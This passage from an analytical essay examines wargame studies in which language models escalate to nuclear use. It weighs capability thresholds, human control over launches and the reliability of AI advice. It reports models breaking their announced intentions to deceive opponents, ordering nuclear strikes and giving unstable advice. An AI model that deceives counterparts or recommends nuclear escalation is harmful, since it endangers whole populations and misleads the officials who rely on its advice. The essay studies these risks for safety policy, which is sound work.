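or 45%. The models and scenarios differ too much for this to explain Payne's results, but a long crisis can clearly become dangerous even if neither side reacts to the other.

Payne's games do contain some evidence of reaction. In the scenario about allies, the result depended heavily on who was playing:

| Players | Highest rung reached | Length of game |
|---|---|---|
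| Claude and Gemini | 850 (threat to destroy cities) | 16 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | 575 (nuclear attack on a military base) | 19 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 125 (nuclear signalling) | 40 turns |

Much of the difference came from the disposition of GPT-5.2's opponent rather than from interaction between the models. GPT-5.2 behaved fairly consistently and never went above 250 in this scenario, so it was Claude that reached 575.

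A game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini is better evidence. GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened stronger action than it took. Near the deadline, Gemini cited this pattern and predicted a purely conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war. Gemini's mistake came from the history of that game, so a test of either model alone would have missed it. Accidents can mislead a model in a similar way, because it sees its opponent's escalation but isn't told that it was unintended. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games.

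The models' dispositions therefore seem to explain much of the escalation and their reactions to each other some of it, though these studies can't show how much. Rivera and colleagues suggest pausing a simulation just before an escalation and running that moment many times. Researchers could also replay one side's recorded moves against a live model. If the model escalated just as much against the recording, developers could detect most of the danger by testing one model at a time. Those tests would have to measure the model's tendencies, though, and capability thresholds mostly concern what it is able to do.

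### Orders and advice

The models needed no hacking skill because they only picked actions from a list. They did deceive each other. Claude, for example, usually went further than it had announced once it reached the nuclear levels, but breaking one's word doesn't take unusual skill at persuasion. GPT-3.5 launched nuclear weapons in the simulations despite being far less capable than the models that safety frameworks are meant to catch. If a state gave such a model launch authority and it ordered a launch, a weak agent would have caused severe harm, and the strong reading of the reply would be false.

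Defenders can answer that no state is known to have given an AI model control of nuclear weapons. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). Nine countries have nuclear weapons or, in Israel's case, are widely believed to have them. According to Jensen and colleagues, all of them except Israel and North Korea have promised in some form to leave any decision on nuclear use to people. In 2023, members of the US Congress introduced a bill to require human oversight of nuclear launches.

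This is a good reason to think the risk of an AI model ordering a launch is currently low. It supports the reply less, because human control restricts an agent's authority, as a spending limit does, and doesn't depend on capability thresholds. A government could abandon human control and let a model order a launch even if the model had reached none of the thresholds.

Promises about the final decision also allow AI to be used in the analysis that leads up to it. Payne told Axios that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions, and he expects this to increase as models improve. By July 2023, the US Department of Defense was testing five language models for military planning. Rivera and colleagues worry that officials who rely on such advice might eventually follow it with little thought, which would in effect leave the decisions to the model.

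The danger of a model's bad advice depends heavily on how often leaders reject it. Suppose a model wrongly recommends a nuclear strike in 1% of the crisis decisions that officials put to it. If leaders reject 999 out of 1,000 such recommendations, one decision in 100,000 ends in a strike. If they reject only nine out of ten, one in 1,000 does. This check is weaker still if leaders rely on the same model for their picture of the crisis, because they then have little independent information for judging its advice.

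AI advice may be unstable in ways that a busy official wouldn't notice. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model each question about escalation five times, with the possible answers in a different order each time, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. An official could discover the inconsistent answers by asking several times, but would have to ask on behalf of other countries to discover that the advice varies by country.

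AI advice could also make leaders more cautious. In the same study, Gemini recommended no escalation in 58% of its answers, although it also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model. None of these experiments put a human leader between the model and the decision, so they can't show whether AI advice would make war more or less likely. They also leave out most of what shapes a real crisis, such as domestic politics, launch procedures and the leaders' fear for their own families. Rivera and colleagues note that people in similar wargames have tended to act more cautiously than the models did.

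### A threshold for strategic reasoning

A defender could also propose adding strategic reasoning, with its own threshold, to the list of component abilities. Strategic reasoning can be measured. Payne compared each model's predictions with its opponent's next move. On average, Claude was off by 85 points on the ladder, GPT-5.2 by 97 and Gemini by 149.

A capability threshold is useful only if danger rises with capability, and the pattern in these simulations is unclear. Claude was the best forecaster and reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, more often than the other models. But Gemini, the worst forecaster, was the only model to choose all-out war. In the earlier experiment, GPT-4 was more capable than GPT-3.5 but far less violent, so a threshold for advanced strategic skill would have flagged the less violent model.

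A limit on how often a model recommends nuclear use would make more sense. Testers would need to vary the language, deadline, country and opponent, and judge the model by its worst results rather than its average. The EU code already lets companies include a model's tendencies in their risk tiers. Anthropic's threshold for systems with extensive access is also relevant, but it concerns sabotage, and the models in these games were doing the job the researchers gave them.

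Developers can also limit authority directly through rules on how customers use a model. Rivera and colleagues noted in their 2024 study that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all prohibited military uses at the time. Such a rule applies to weak and strong models alike. But a government that wanted an AI adviser could choose a comparable model from a developer with no such rule, or build its own.
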